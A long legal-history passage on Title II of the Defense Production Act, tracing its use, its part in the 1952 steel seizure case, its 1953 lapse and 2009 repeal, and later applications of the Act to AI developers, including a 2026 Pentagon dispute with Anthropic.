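The clearest statement about the use of Title II is in a footnote to the opinions in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in June 1952. The footnote quotes the new condemnation clause and states that the government had filed no declarations of taking or condemnation cases against any of the steel properties in dispute. It does not show whether the government used Title II against other property.

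There is little other documentation of Title II takings. The Code's notes on section 201 list its amendments and end date but no takings. Bell's account of the first months of mobilization covers agencies, prices, wages and production but mentions no requisitions. These omissions don't show that the government never used the power, since one wouldn't expect Code notes to list seized property, and Bell was writing about seventy years of the DPA.

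There is some indirect evidence that any use was limited. In *The Defense Production Act of 1950: Vital Defense and Emergency Acquisition Authority for 2002* (2002), Major Matthew Ruane, an Air Force lawyer, writes that people in 1950 generally saw the Act as weaker than the executive's powers in the Second World War, and as something to use sparingly. He cites Alfred Scanlan, a lawyer for the Defense Department's Munitions Board, who published an overview of the Act in 1951.

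Ruane also lists articles that other lawyers wrote about the Act in 1951 and 1952. They deal with the organization of mobilization, price controls, economic freedom, the enforcement of production orders and the Controlled Materials Plan, which allocated steel, copper and aluminum. None of the titles mentions requisition or condemnation. If the government had been taking factories or large stocks of goods, some of these lawyers would have had clients to defend and would probably have written about it. They might not have written about a handful of small takings.

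Condemnations should be easier to trace than requisitions, because each began with a court filing. A declaration of taking had to cite the statute that authorized it, so searching district court files from August 1951 to June 1953 for section 201, or for its Code citation, 50 U.S.C. App. 2081, should find the cases. The files would also record the deposit, the owner's name and the final price.

A requisition could leave much less of a record. If the owner accepted the award, there was no lawsuit, and the only record might be an order and a payment voucher in an agency's files. If the owner refused, the three-year limit allowed a suit as late as 1956. Reported court decisions would therefore overrepresent takings in which the price was disputed.

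The annual reports of the Joint Committee on Defense Production are the most promising single source, since a member of Congress who wanted to know how often officials were taking private property would have asked that committee. A count of zero in those reports would be strong evidence that there were no cases, but so far there is only a lack of known cases.

### How the government got what it needed by other means

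Officials had several ways to obtain goods without taking them, and most were cheaper or came with stronger penalties.

Willfully disobeying a priority order was a crime, unlike refusing to hand over requisitioned goods, and the threat of prosecution alone would have persuaded most manufacturers to comply. A priority order also added new lathes to the total supply, while requisitioning the crated lathes only moved them from a car maker to an engine plant.

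Allocation reduced the need to requisition materials, because an official who could decide where next quarter's copper went did not usually have to take copper already in a warehouse. Once the President listed a material as scarce in the Federal Register, the ban on hoarding also gave companies a reason to stop building up the excessive inventories that Truman had wanted to requisition.

Unlike requisitions, purchases had their own budget, which Congress had allowed for Title III. The government could use it to buy metals, minerals and other raw materials, or promise to buy them later so that a mine would open. It could pay more than the market price if no cheaper method would effectively increase supply, or if it needed the purchase to secure supplies from overseas. Truman later put a Defense Materials Procurement Administrator in charge of these purchases, in an order available on the American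 Presidency Project's site.

Title III also let the President install government-owned equipment in private factories, a less obvious substitute for requisition. If the aircraft-engine plant lacked forty lathes, an agency could buy them, using a priority order to get them quickly, and place them in the plant while keeping ownership. The plant got its machines without the government taking them from another owner. But the lathes still had to be built, so requisition kept an advantage when the plant needed them within days.

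The administration's general strategy also gave it good reason to finance new factories and little reason to take over existing ones, because it wanted both military and civilian production. Truman's economic advisers wanted to beat only "many of our plowshares into swords", as Bell quotes them, and Wilson's office tried to add defense production to the civilian economy instead of replacing it. New factories need land, which may be why Congress added condemnation in the middle of this expansion. Condemnation may have been used more than requisition for the same reason, although most owners of suitable sites would presumably have sold.

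Section 18 of the Universal Military Training and Service Act, the military draft law, gave the President a separate power over companies that refused to produce. He could place a compulsory order for goods that Congress had authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission. If a company refused the order, or failed to deliver the right quantity or quality on time, the government could take immediate possession of the plant, run it and pay a fair rent. Managers who willfully refused could go to prison for up to three years. Section 18 required neither a deposit nor a prior attempt to buy the plant, so for weapons and military supplies the government could take over an uncooperative factory faster this way than by condemnation.

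## 1952: why Truman did not use Title II to seize the steel mills

In April 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills under a power he claimed from the Constitution, rather than under Title II, the draft law's section 18 or any other statute that authorized seizures. The steel companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ended the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which became the leading case on when a President may act without Congress's permission. Title II was then in force, so the lawyers and several of the justices had to explain how it related to the case.

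### From the strike notice to the ruling

On November 1, 1951, the United Steelworkers of America told the steel companies that it wanted changes to wages and working conditions in a new contract, since the existing one expired on December 31. The two sides did not reach an agreement, and on December 18 the union gave notice that it would strike when the contract expired. Four days later Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which administered wage controls under the DPA, and the union postponed the strike.

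The Board recommended terms on March 20. The union accepted them, but the companies refused. The companies wanted higher steel prices to match any wage increase, and the government's price officials thought this would wreck the effort to control inflation.

On April 4 the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. Truman signed Executive Order 10340 a few hours before the deadline, when the mills were already closing. He directed Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep managing their plants on behalf of the United States, and the union called off the strike. The next morning Truman reported to Congress and offered to cooperate if it preferred another course. Congress neither approved nor reversed the seizure.

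The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. On April 29 Judge Pine of the federal district court in Washington ruled the seizure illegal, and the steelworkers walked out. They called off this second strike on May 2, after the court of appeals suspended Pine's order. The Supreme Court heard the case on May 12 and upheld Pine's order on June 2, by six votes to three.

### The government's explanation

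Solicitor General Perlman and other government lawyers discussed Title II in their *Brief for Petitioner*, mainly to show that the companies did not need an injunction. A court normally grants one only if money could not make up for the harm. The lawyers argued that the companies could sue for just compensation in the Court of Claims, as long as some statute had authorized the taking.

They named two such statutes, Title II and section 18. Truman had not followed the procedure in either, but they argued that this did not affect the companies' right to be paid. Their main precedent was *Hurley v. Kincaid*, in which a landowner tried to stop flood-control work on the Mississippi until the government condemned the right to flood his land. The statutes in that case, like section 201(b), provided for petitioning a court and depositing money, but officials had done neither. The Supreme Court still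 refused an injunction, because the owner could sue for the same compensation afterwards.

The lawyers then had to explain why Truman had not used section 201(b), which let the government condemn the temporary use of a factory. They wrote that conditions would have justified using it, but that the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand."

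According to a footnote in the *Brief for Petitioner*, the Department of Justice itself proposed the 1951 amendment that moved real estate from requisition to condemnation. The department said it wanted convenience and efficiency, and to follow the traditional practice for land. Congress may also have wanted to protect owners. Because of the amendment, Truman could not use the quicker procedure of requisition to take the mills.

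### The companies' reply

The companies used the same statutes against the government. U.S. Steel cited section 18 and section 201 in its complaint, and the Youngstown company cited section 18. They argued that Congress had set out how a President could take a plant, and that Truman had not followed that procedure.

The steel companies also argued that a later suit for money would not be enough. If the Court of Claims paid only for authorized takings, an illegal seizure might leave them with nothing. Government lawyers promised in three courts not to contest that court's jurisdiction, but the Supreme Court thought its earlier decisions left the matter in doubt. The companies also feared harm that would be hard to value in money, such as Sawyer misusing their trade secrets, putting incompetent managers in charge or granting the wage increases they had refused.

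The companies also objected that Truman had not tried the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let the President ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days if it endangered national health or safety. The government answered that the union had already waited 99 days voluntarily, and that forcing it to wait another 80 would be unfair and would discourage unions from cooperating in future.

### Could Truman have used Title II?

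Requisition would have been little help. After the 1951 amendment, officials could requisition finished steel but, on the better reading of the law, not a working mill. Officials said in sworn statements that there were no appreciable stocks of steel, so taking them would not have replaced production for long.

Even under the 1950 text, Truman would have had trouble making one of the three required findings. He could easily have shown that defense needed the mills, since Defense Secretary Lovett swore that 84 percent of the output of certain alloy steel went into military products. He could also have shown that the need was immediate and that there was no other adequate source, because the whole industry was about to stop. But he would also have had to find that the government had exhausted all other means of getting the use of the mills on fair and reasonable terms. The companies could have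 pointed to a Taft-Hartley injunction, or to the price increase they had asked for, as remaining alternatives.

Condemnation suited the mills better than requisition because Truman only had to consider the taking necessary in the interest of national defense, and he had already said so in his executive order. He could have skipped negotiations on the ground that delay would harm defense.

The paperwork was an obstacle because the government would have had to prepare a declaration of taking for every site, in many court districts, to get possession quickly. But once the papers and the money were ready, it could have filed and asked a judge for possession the same day.

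Four days' notice of a strike was probably too little time for all this, but the government had known for much longer that a strike was possible. Truman referred the dispute to the Board 108 days before he seized the mills, and the Board reported 19 days before the seizure. Officials could have drafted the declarations in that time.

Truman had reason to hesitate over seizing the mills. In 1947 Senator Taft had warned that if seizure became a routine remedy, whichever side expected to gain from it would stop bargaining in good faith. If government surveyors had appeared at the mills in February, the union or the companies might have waited for the government to take over.

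The government would also have had to deposit its full estimate of just compensation. For temporary use, this would have been closer to rent than to a purchase price. Suppose one company's mills were worth $300 million and a fair rent was 8 percent a year. For three months' use, the government would have deposited $6 million, and the company could normally have drawn at least $4.5 million of it at once. To condemn the mills outright, the government would have had to deposit $300 million.

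Even the rent would have been a large sum across the industry, and the government doubted that it owed nearly that much. Its lawyers thought the seizure might cause the companies no loss. Under the executive order, the companies kept collecting revenue and could still pay dividends, and the Treasury did not have to pay anything in advance.

Truman also did not use section 18, which let him seize any plant that failed to fill a compulsory order for military steel. Delay and deposits do not account for that choice. Justice Clark said the government had never explained why it could not have used section 18 in time. He gave the example of an enameling company in Pennsylvania, where officials served a compulsory order in September 1918 and seized the plant the same day.

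Truman's lawyers probably thought he did not need a statute. They relied on earlier seizures, including President Roosevelt's takeover of a California aircraft plant during a strike in June 1941. Robert Jackson had defended that seizure as Attorney General. By 1952 he was on the Supreme Court, where he wrote that the two seizures were different and that his past advocacy should not bind him as a judge.

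### What the justices made of Title II

All six justices in the majority wrote opinions, and they did not agree on how much the statutes mattered.

Justice Black, writing for the Court, held that the President's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. He noted that Title II and section 18 both allowed takings under certain conditions, and that the government admitted it had not met them. He found nothing in the Constitution that gave the President the power. Black therefore treated Title II only as a source of authority that Truman had not used.

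Black's account of the government's admission seems to conflict with the brief, in which the government's lawyers wrote that conditions justified using section 201(b). Black and the lawyers probably meant different conditions. The lawyers were writing about the defense need for steel, while Black may have meant the declaration and deposit that the government had never made.

Justices Clark and Burton gave more weight to what Congress had provided. Burton mentioned section 201 in a footnote as a seizure power that Congress had granted for conditions "not present here". Clark wrote that the DPA gave the President no power to seize real property except through ordinary condemnation. Clark's statement supports the narrower reading of the 1951 amendment more directly than Jackson's list of routes does.

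Justice Frankfurter wrote little about Title II. He relied on the history of the Taft-Hartley Act, during which Congress considered and rejected letting the President seize plants to prevent dangerous shutdowns. The House voted down one such amendment by more than three to one. Frankfurter also examined Title V of the DPA, on labor disputes, and found no sign that Congress had changed its mind.

On that reasoning, Frankfurter might have objected even if Truman had condemned the mills properly, because the purpose would still have been to stop a strike. But Congress had written no exception for strikes into section 201(b), and Justice Douglas had no doubt that the government could constitutionally condemn a plant to promote industrial peace if Congress authorized it. So a proper condemnation would have had a good chance of surviving a court challenge.

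Chief Justice Vinson, dissenting with Justices Reed and Minton, thought Title II supported Truman's position. Congress had let the President requisition equipment and condemn land for the defense program, even where the need was not necessarily crucial. Vinson thought Congress could hardly have meant to forbid a seizure on which the whole program depended. His argument explains why Congress might have wanted the mills to keep running, but not why the President could ignore the deposit and court case that Congress required for using the power.

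### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now usually begin with Jackson's concurrence. He argued that a President's power varies with what Congress has done, and he described three situations.

When Congress expressly or implicitly authorizes an action, the President has all his own power plus all that Congress can delegate. Jackson wrote that courts would give a seizure under a statute the strongest presumption in its favor. Truman could have claimed both advantages if he had condemned the steel mills under section 201(b).

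When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President can rely only on his own authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the President and Congress may share power or it may be unclear which of them has it. Congress's inaction may in practice invite the President to act. Jackson expected the result to depend more on events than on legal theory.

The President's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He can then win only if the Constitution gives him the power and also puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

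Jackson put the steel seizure in this last situation. The government conceded that Congress had not authorized it, and Jackson thought Congress had left no gap for the President to fill. Congress had provided section 18 and Title II for the government's own needs, and Taft-Hartley for protecting the economy in general. Because Truman had not used Title II, its existence counted against him.

### What the lapse means for a President who acts alone

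Title II lapsed about a year after the decision. A President who took a factory for defense today, with no other statute to rely on, could not claim that Congress had authorized it. The dispute would be over whether Congress had withheld the power or left the question open.

Congress has arguably withheld the power to seize property. It granted the power for a limited time, and that limit would mean little if the President could go on taking property afterwards. Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorized seizures, each time setting a time limit, tying the power to a defined emergency or repealing it soon afterwards. In 2009 Congress also voted to repeal Title II, while leaving narrower powers in other laws, such as the atomic energy law. Jackson's reasoning suggests that when Congress chooses which property a President may take, it means to exclude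 the rest.

The other view is that Congress can end a grant of power without prohibiting the action it authorized. Title II was no longer in force by 2009, so members of Congress could vote to delete it without deciding what a President may do in an emergency. Clark's concurrence supports this view. He thought a President must follow any procedure Congress had laid down for the crisis at hand, but that otherwise the President's power depended on how grave the situation was. Title II was one such procedure, so without it a later President might have more freedom under Clark's test than Truman did.

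Frankfurter's opinion dealt with an earlier seizure power that had also lapsed. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the President seize plants until hostilities ended on December 31, 1946. Frankfurter relied on the fact that Congress had later debated a new seizure power and rejected it, rather than on the old power's expiry. Title II's end date alone is weaker evidence. To make an equally strong case, an owner would need evidence from 1953 or 2009 that Congress had considered the power and decided that the President should not have it.

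This difference would not have mattered to Black and Douglas, since both required an act of Congress. Douglas reasoned that only Congress can raise the money to pay for a taking, so only Congress can authorize one. Burton did not decide whether a President could act alone in an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and Frankfurter did not decide whether a President could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. A President responding to an attack would thus have a serious argument, but one who merely needed equipment that its owner refused to sell would probably lose.

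The lapse also weakens the government's argument against injunctions. In 1952 its lawyers could cite Title II as proof that Congress had authorized takings of this kind, and could tell the owners to sue for money. If no statute covered the property, an owner could argue more convincingly that payment was uncertain and that a court should order the government to return it.

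## 1953 to 2009: why Congress let Title II end, and its later repeal

Title II was due to expire with the rest of the DPA on June 30, 1952, the same month as the steel case. In February, Truman asked Congress to extend the Act for two years (Truman Library, 1952). He wrote that it let the government channel materials to defense, help expand essential production and help small businesses take part. He did not include requisition in that list.

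Congress gave Truman about half the time he wanted. It passed the amending Act, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 429* (1952), late on Saturday, June 28, and he signed it on Monday, hours before the old powers would have ended. The price, wage and labor titles evidently ran to April 30, 1953, and Title II ran to June 30, 1953, with the other production powers. These dates fit a July 1 statement, also at the Truman Library, in which Truman hoped the country could get through "the next 10 months" without serious damage to the economy.

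While Congress was working on the extension, the Senate rejected an amendment that included a new seizure power. It would have created a National Emergency Price and Wage Board to handle strikes and lockouts that endangered national defense, with a formula for government seizure in certain cases. The amendment failed 68 to 12 on June 10, eight days after the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, according to Voteview's *82nd Congress > Senate > Vote 270*.

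An owner could cite that vote today to argue that the Senate considered letting the President seize plants during strikes and refused. The vote is weaker evidence about Title II, because senators had to accept or reject the board and the seizure formula together, and some may have objected only to the board. Congress also extended Title II itself within three weeks of the vote.

### The last day of Title II

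When Eisenhower became President on January 20, 1953, some senators were already impatient to end economic controls. The Charlotte News reported that month that Senator John Bricker of Ohio wanted the Senate Banking Committee to advise Eisenhower to suspend wage, price and rent controls on his first day in office.

In his *State of the Union Address* of February 2, 1953, Eisenhower supported removing most controls. He accepted that some prices would rise and others would fall, in a passage that OnTheIssues reproduces in *Dwight Eisenhower Corporations*. He wanted to keep federal rent control only where housing was seriously short, and to end controls on materials and products "except with respect to defense priorities" and scarce, critical items essential for defense.

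The Senate Banking Committee had held hearings from December 27, 1952, to April 1. The published hearings, *Standby economic controls* (1953), covered two bills. S. 753 would have provided standby economic controls, meaning powers the government holds in reserve. S. 1081, which became the 1953 Act, proposed temporary controls. The committee was divided over S. 1081. The catalogue entry for its *Report from the Committee on Banking and Currency to accompany S. 1081* (1953) lists minority views by Bricker, Bennett and Goldwater and separate views by Capehart.

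The House committee held its own hearings from May 21 to June 2. A conference of members from both houses then reported a common text on June 16. That agreement evidently did not settle the matter, because Congress published a second conference report on June 30, the last day the DPA's production powers were in force. Eisenhower signed the Act that day.

Under section 11 of the new Act, Title II ended at the close of June 30, while most of Titles I, III and VII continued for two more years. The Act's official description was still "to provide authority for temporary economic controls", although it did not restore the price and wage controls that had ended in April. The Act is Public Law 95 of the 83rd Congress. A Congressional Research Service report misprints the number as P.L. 85-95, which would be a law from 1957.

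Congress probably let Title II end deliberately, since section 11 mentions it by number. In the same section, Congress let the DPA's provisions on small defense plants run until July 31, and in a separate resolution it extended a group of other emergency provisions from July 1 to August 1. A member who wanted more time to consider the requisition power could have asked for a similar extension.

*Executive Order 10467* (Eisenhower, 1953) kept Truman's delegations in force only for functions that the 1953 Act continued. Officials who held the requisition power on June 30 therefore lost it on July 1, without any order that mentioned requisition.

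### Why Congress did not renew it

The reasons Congress let Title II lapse are much less well documented than the dates. In its history of the Act, the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172* records that Congress allowed four titles to lapse in 1953 but does not explain why Title II was among them. Nobody is known to have asked Congress to keep the power that year. If a defense agency asked, the request should be in the House committee's 374 pages of hearings or the 29-page report that followed.

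There is good evidence that many politicians disliked price and wage controls. Bricker wanted them ended immediately, and Eisenhower called freedom in prices and collective bargaining characteristic of a free people. The controls were also expensive to run. According to a 1983 policy paper in the Reagan Library's *WHORM Subject File Code* (2026), a collection of White House records, direct controls in the Korean War required 17,000 paid staff.

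The claim that the same dislike ended Title II is an inference. Price controls affected every shop and household, while requisition affected few owners, if any. In his July 1952 statement, Truman complained that every lobby looking for favors had attacked that year's bill. Congress had exempted all fruits and vegetables from price control, and he warned that the new rent provisions could raise rents for about six million families. But he said the production and allocation provisions had hardly changed. If manufacturers had been worried about requisition, they could have attacked Title II in the same bill, and Truman would probably have complained about that too.

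A better clue is in Eisenhower's remarks on materials, which show that he wanted to keep defense priorities and some control over scarce and critical items. In the 1953 Act, Congress kept priority orders and limited general control of the civilian market to a "scarce and critical material essential to the national defense", which is close to his wording. The administration seems to have started from a short list of powers it wanted to keep, and requisition was not on it. This would explain how Title II could end without anyone arguing against it, though it does not show that Eisenhower or his advisers ever discussed the title.

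Another plausible reason Congress let Title II end is that the Korean War was nearly over. Negotiators signed the armistice on July 27, 1953, less than four weeks after Title II ended. Congress was also preparing for defense contracts to end. The 1953 Act covered loans to contractors whose contracts the government was terminating, and it let the President move surplus metals and minerals into the national stockpile.

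Yet Congress thought mobilization was still under way, and declared in section 2 of the same Act that it required "some diversion of certain materials and facilities from civilian use". It also changed a date in the provisions on Title III purchases from 1962 to 1963, so it expected parts of the program to continue for another decade. Members who wanted this diversion but let the power to take property expire presumably thought that priority orders and allocations would be enough.

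The end of the fighting also explains the loss of requisition better than the loss of condemnation. Requisition required an immediate need, which the President would have struggled to show in peacetime. Condemnation had no such test, so the government could still have used it during a long buildup. Congress could have kept subsection (b) while ending subsection (a), but nothing in the 1953 Act indicates that members considered this.

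Congress may also have been less willing to keep Title II if officials had rarely used it. There are few signs that they took property under it during the war, so they would have had little experience to cite in its defense. But Congress often keeps emergency powers that nobody has used, and officials may have taken more property than the evidence suggests.

Members may also have relied on the seizure powers in other laws. Section 18 of the draft law and the taking provisions of the atomic energy law were still in force, though neither would have covered every case. If the Ohio company had had another forty lathes crated for a car maker in July 1953, the government could have given priority to an order for new ones or tried to redirect the crated ones through an allocation, but it could no longer have taken the crated ones and paid afterwards. No known statement from 1953 shows that members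 compared the remaining laws this way, so this explanation is also an inference.

The steel seizure probably doesn't explain why Congress let Title II lapse. The ruling on the seizure came a year before the lapse, but Congress renewed Title II less than a month after that ruling. Resentment of Truman might have made members less willing to defend the power in 1953, but he had left office by then.

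Title II most likely expired because no one pushed to extend it. Under the 1952 Act it would evidently have ended on June 30 by default, so its opponents did not have to win a vote against it. Its supporters would have had to add it to a bill that both houses were still negotiating on the final day.

### Takings that were not finished

If officials had requisitioned the Ohio company's lathes on June 20, 1953, and had not set an award by June 30, Section 706 would still have let the company sue for payment.

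The 75 percent advance would have been less certain, because it depended on an award and the President's authority to make one came from Title II. Officials might reasonably have concluded that they had to finish what they had started. If they had decided instead that their authority had ended, the company would have had to sue for the full value of the lathes without receiving an advance first.

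If the government had filed a declaration of taking for condemned land and made the deposit by June 30, the court only had to decide the price. If it had filed just a petition, the owner could have argued that the government no longer had authority to acquire the property. Government lawyers could have replied that section 706 protected suits begun before the title ended, but it is less clear that the government had a right to the land before judgment. The safest course would have been to file any outstanding declarations by then.

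The right to buy property back raised a longer-lasting problem. Suppose the government had condemned a workshop in 1952 and stopped needing it in 1958. The former owner could argue that the right to buy it back dated from 1952. The government could answer that the right depended on the President's decision in 1958, five years after section 201 lapsed, that the defense program no longer needed the workshop. The owner seems to have the fairer argument, since the chance to recover the building was part of the terms on which Congress had allowed the taking.

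Section 12 of the 1953 Act broadened section 717(c), the DPA's savings clause, which let certain activities continue after a power had ended. The change let agencies wind up guaranteed loans in an orderly way and avoid undue hardship to borrowers who were returning to civilian production. Congress added nothing about property the government had taken. Members may have thought section 706 was enough, or there may have been few claims to worry about.

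### The Defense Resources Act

Congress extended the rest of the DPA twice in 1955 and again in 1956, 1958 and 1960, according to the amendment history in Justia's *Title 50, Appendix*. It extended the act many more times after that, but never used any of these extensions to restore Title II. The Joint Committee on Defense Production might have been a natural place to argue for restoring the title. But the committee received its last funding in 1977, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and Congress removed the committee from the statute in 1992.

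The closest known attempt to restore such powers was a draft bill, the Defense Resources Act, which executive branch officials kept ready for the President to send to Congress in an emergency. The draft dated from November 1972, and the administration disclosed it to Congress in 1983, during a House subcommittee briefing on the DPA.

Much of what is known about the draft comes from a survey of emergency powers dated December 31, 1982, which the Reagan Library has released with many passages blacked out. A working group of the Emergency Mobilization Preparedness Board, a body of officials from several departments, wrote the survey to help decision-makers determine what they could legally do in a crisis.

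The working group described two sets of emergency documents. Plan D was for a nuclear attack on the United States and included 22 documents that the President could use immediately before or after one. The other set, called "Other than Plan D", was compiled by the Office of Emergency Preparedness in 1972 for a conventional war or another national emergency. The working group compared it to a recipe book of draft statutes, regulations and orders. The group listed the Defense Resources Act in this second set, so the bill was not only for nuclear war.

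The working group's legal reason for wanting a statute was its view that, without a declared war or an attack on the country, the President's own power over the economy was fairly narrow and Congress's was fairly broad. It relied on the steel case and Jackson's three categories. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had similarly advised in 1980 that a President's actions would "rarely be justified" by the commander-in-chief power alone. A President who wanted to take factories in a crisis short of war would therefore have needed Congress to act first.

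The bill would have let the President act immediately "to mobilize fully the Nation's resources". Its Title VII covered prices, wages, rents and consumer rationing, Title VIII covered credit, and Title IX covered labor disputes. Titles IV, V and VI of the 1950 Act had covered these subjects until they also ended in 1953. Because the draft would have restored most of what Congress had allowed to lapse, leaving out requisition would have been odd.

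Later descriptions of the draft mention a title on seizing industrial plants and provisions on the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. These descriptions are too brief to show whether an owner would have received an advance payment, or whether the President would have had to try other means first. The 1982 survey does not cover these points, because the working group dealt only with economic stabilization and public finance. It is therefore uncertain whether the drafters simply copied section 201.

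The President would not have had to declare a national emergency to use these powers. That difference would have had little effect in 1950, but it mattered more after Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires a President who relies on emergency powers to declare an emergency and specify the statutes being used. It also requires Congress to meet every six months to consider ending the emergency. Powers that did not depend on a declaration would probably have escaped these checks, unless Congress had included the same checks in the bill. The drafters of 1972 could not have planned this, because the Act came four years later.

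Officials also drafted an executive order to go with the bill. It would have created an Office of Defense Resources and delegated most of the new authority to its director, who could delegate it further. If the final bill had included requisition, the director would probably have held that power along with most of the other controls. Truman had made a similar arrangement with the Defense Production Administrator in 1951.

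By July 1983 the working group had also written a narrower bill to use if submitting the Defense Resources Act was not feasible. That draft, also at the Reagan Library, was a simplified version of a 1970 law. It would have let the President control prices, rents, wages, salaries, dividends and interest rates, but it had no requisition power. The group was working on economic stabilization, so the omission does not show that other officials thought requisition unnecessary.

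In January 1984, officials were still revising the larger bill, drafting an amendment to its title on emergency federal financing. The Board planned to discuss the whole package that July, but Congress never enacted the bill.

A standby bill saves little time. In 1950, with the country already at war, 51 days passed between Truman's request and the signing of the law. A finished draft would have spared officials the first days of writing, but Congress could still have held hearings, rewritten the bill or rejected it. Only a law already in force would be much help to a government that needs particular machines within days.

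### The 2009 repeal

Congress repealed Title II in 2009 while hurrying to renew the rest of the DPA, because most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30. Senators Christopher Dodd and Richard Shelby, the chairman and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, introduced S. 1677 on September 16. According to the Congressional Research Service, both houses had passed it by September 23. The President signed it on September 30.

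Section 2(a)(2) of Public Law 111-67 repealed section 201. The Code's note on the section, in Justia's *Sec. 2081* (2010), gives the date and citation of the repeal but not the reason for it.

Congress probably meant the repeal only to remove provisions that had already lapsed. The three other titles it repealed had also been without force since 1953. The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed within a week. Members would probably have debated it longer if they had thought they were deciding whether a President should be able to take private property. The repeal is therefore weak evidence that Congress in 2009 deliberately denied the President that power.

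The changes with practical effect were to the parts of the Act still in force. Congress extended most of those parts to September 30, 2014, and added homeland security and help for foreign countries' critical infrastructure to the definition of national defense. It also removed several limits on the President's Title III powers. On July 29, 2014, the House passed H.R. 4809, which would have restored several of those limits. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill does not mention bringing back the requisition power.

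## 2023 to 2026: the Defense Production Act applied to AI without Title II

Since Title II ended, the DPA has not let a President take anyone's property, but two administrations have tried to apply its remaining powers to AI companies. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to make developers report on their models. In 2026 officials under President Trump threatened to use it against Anthropic and, according to a report that the Pentagon denies, discussed using it to pressure Nvidia.

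### The 2023 reporting order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on October 30, 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies, which a President can usually do without a new law. Section 4.2 needed a statutory basis because it placed duties on companies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, points out that Biden relied on the DPA for that authority.

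The section generally applied to companies developing a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), more than any known model had used at the time. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They also had to report the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do something dangerous. Anyone who owned a large compute cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold for a large cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that rate would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

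The Commerce Department relied on section 705, the same power to demand information that officials could have used in 1951 to look for stockpiled copper. Section 705 does not let the government tell a company what to do after it reports. A developer could have reported that its model had failed a safety test and released the model the next day without breaking the reporting rule.

In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports. It had not finalized the regulation when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 in the Act, so a later President could issue a similar order as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

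Critics could fairly question Biden's use of a defense law. The Mercatus Center lists discrimination and job losses among the concerns behind the order, and neither has much to do with military supply. The reports on computing clusters and dangerous capabilities fit a defense purpose better. If Congress revived the requisition power, a list of clusters would also help the government use it.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

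Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department that barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to the legal publication Lawfare. The dispute over permitted uses worsened after reports that the military had used Claude in its January operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic staff also reportedly asked questions about the operation that, in Lawfare's view, alarmed the Pentagon.

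On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth might use the DPA to compel it to supply Claude on those terms. According to the American Security Project, a Washington research group, he could also cancel the contract or label the company a supply-chain risk under a procurement statute. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who called the talks "good-faith conversations" and said the company wanted to keep supporting national security within what its models could "reliably and responsibly do".

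Some observers noticed that two of the threats were hard to reconcile. Hegseth was proposing to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk while also treating its product as indispensable, according to an Associated Press story carried by Courthouse News.

The DPA threat appears to have concerned priority orders under section 101. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought the legal answer depended on what the government was demanding. There were at least three possibilities, and Hegseth's case was weaker for each successive one.

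He might have wanted Anthropic to supply more of the Claude it already sold, or supply it sooner. This is the ordinary use of a priority order, as in the order for forty lathes.

Alternatively, he might have wanted the same model without the two restrictions, with only the contract changed. Government lawyers could have argued that the power to make a company accept a contract would mean little if the seller controlled the terms. But the Commerce Department's rules on priority orders let a company refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were among those terms, because it had applied them since entering the defense market. The government might have answered that terms of sale cover things like price and delivery, not what a customer does with the product.

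Finally, Hegseth might have wanted Anthropic to train a new version of Claude that would do what the existing one refused to do. The law firm Jones Walker understood the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. According to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, a company can push back against an order for something it does not already produce. The government's best reply would have been that section 101 covers anyone the President finds "capable" of the work, and Anthropic was capable of retraining a model. On that reading, though, the President could have made the Ohio company design a new kind of lathe, which goes well beyond changing the order in which it filled its contracts.

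Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told the Associated Press that he expected litigation if neither side backed down. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned of a "massive legal fight". Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the DPA, objected to the threat. The committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* argued that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize the country's resources in emergencies and protect national security.

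By Friday, February 27, the administration had apparently dropped its DPA threat, Lawfare reported, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. The company would keep serving the military during a six-month transition, and it promised to challenge any such designation in court. The DPA question never reached a judge, and the dispute over the designation was about procurement law, so the reach of section 101 remained as uncertain as before.

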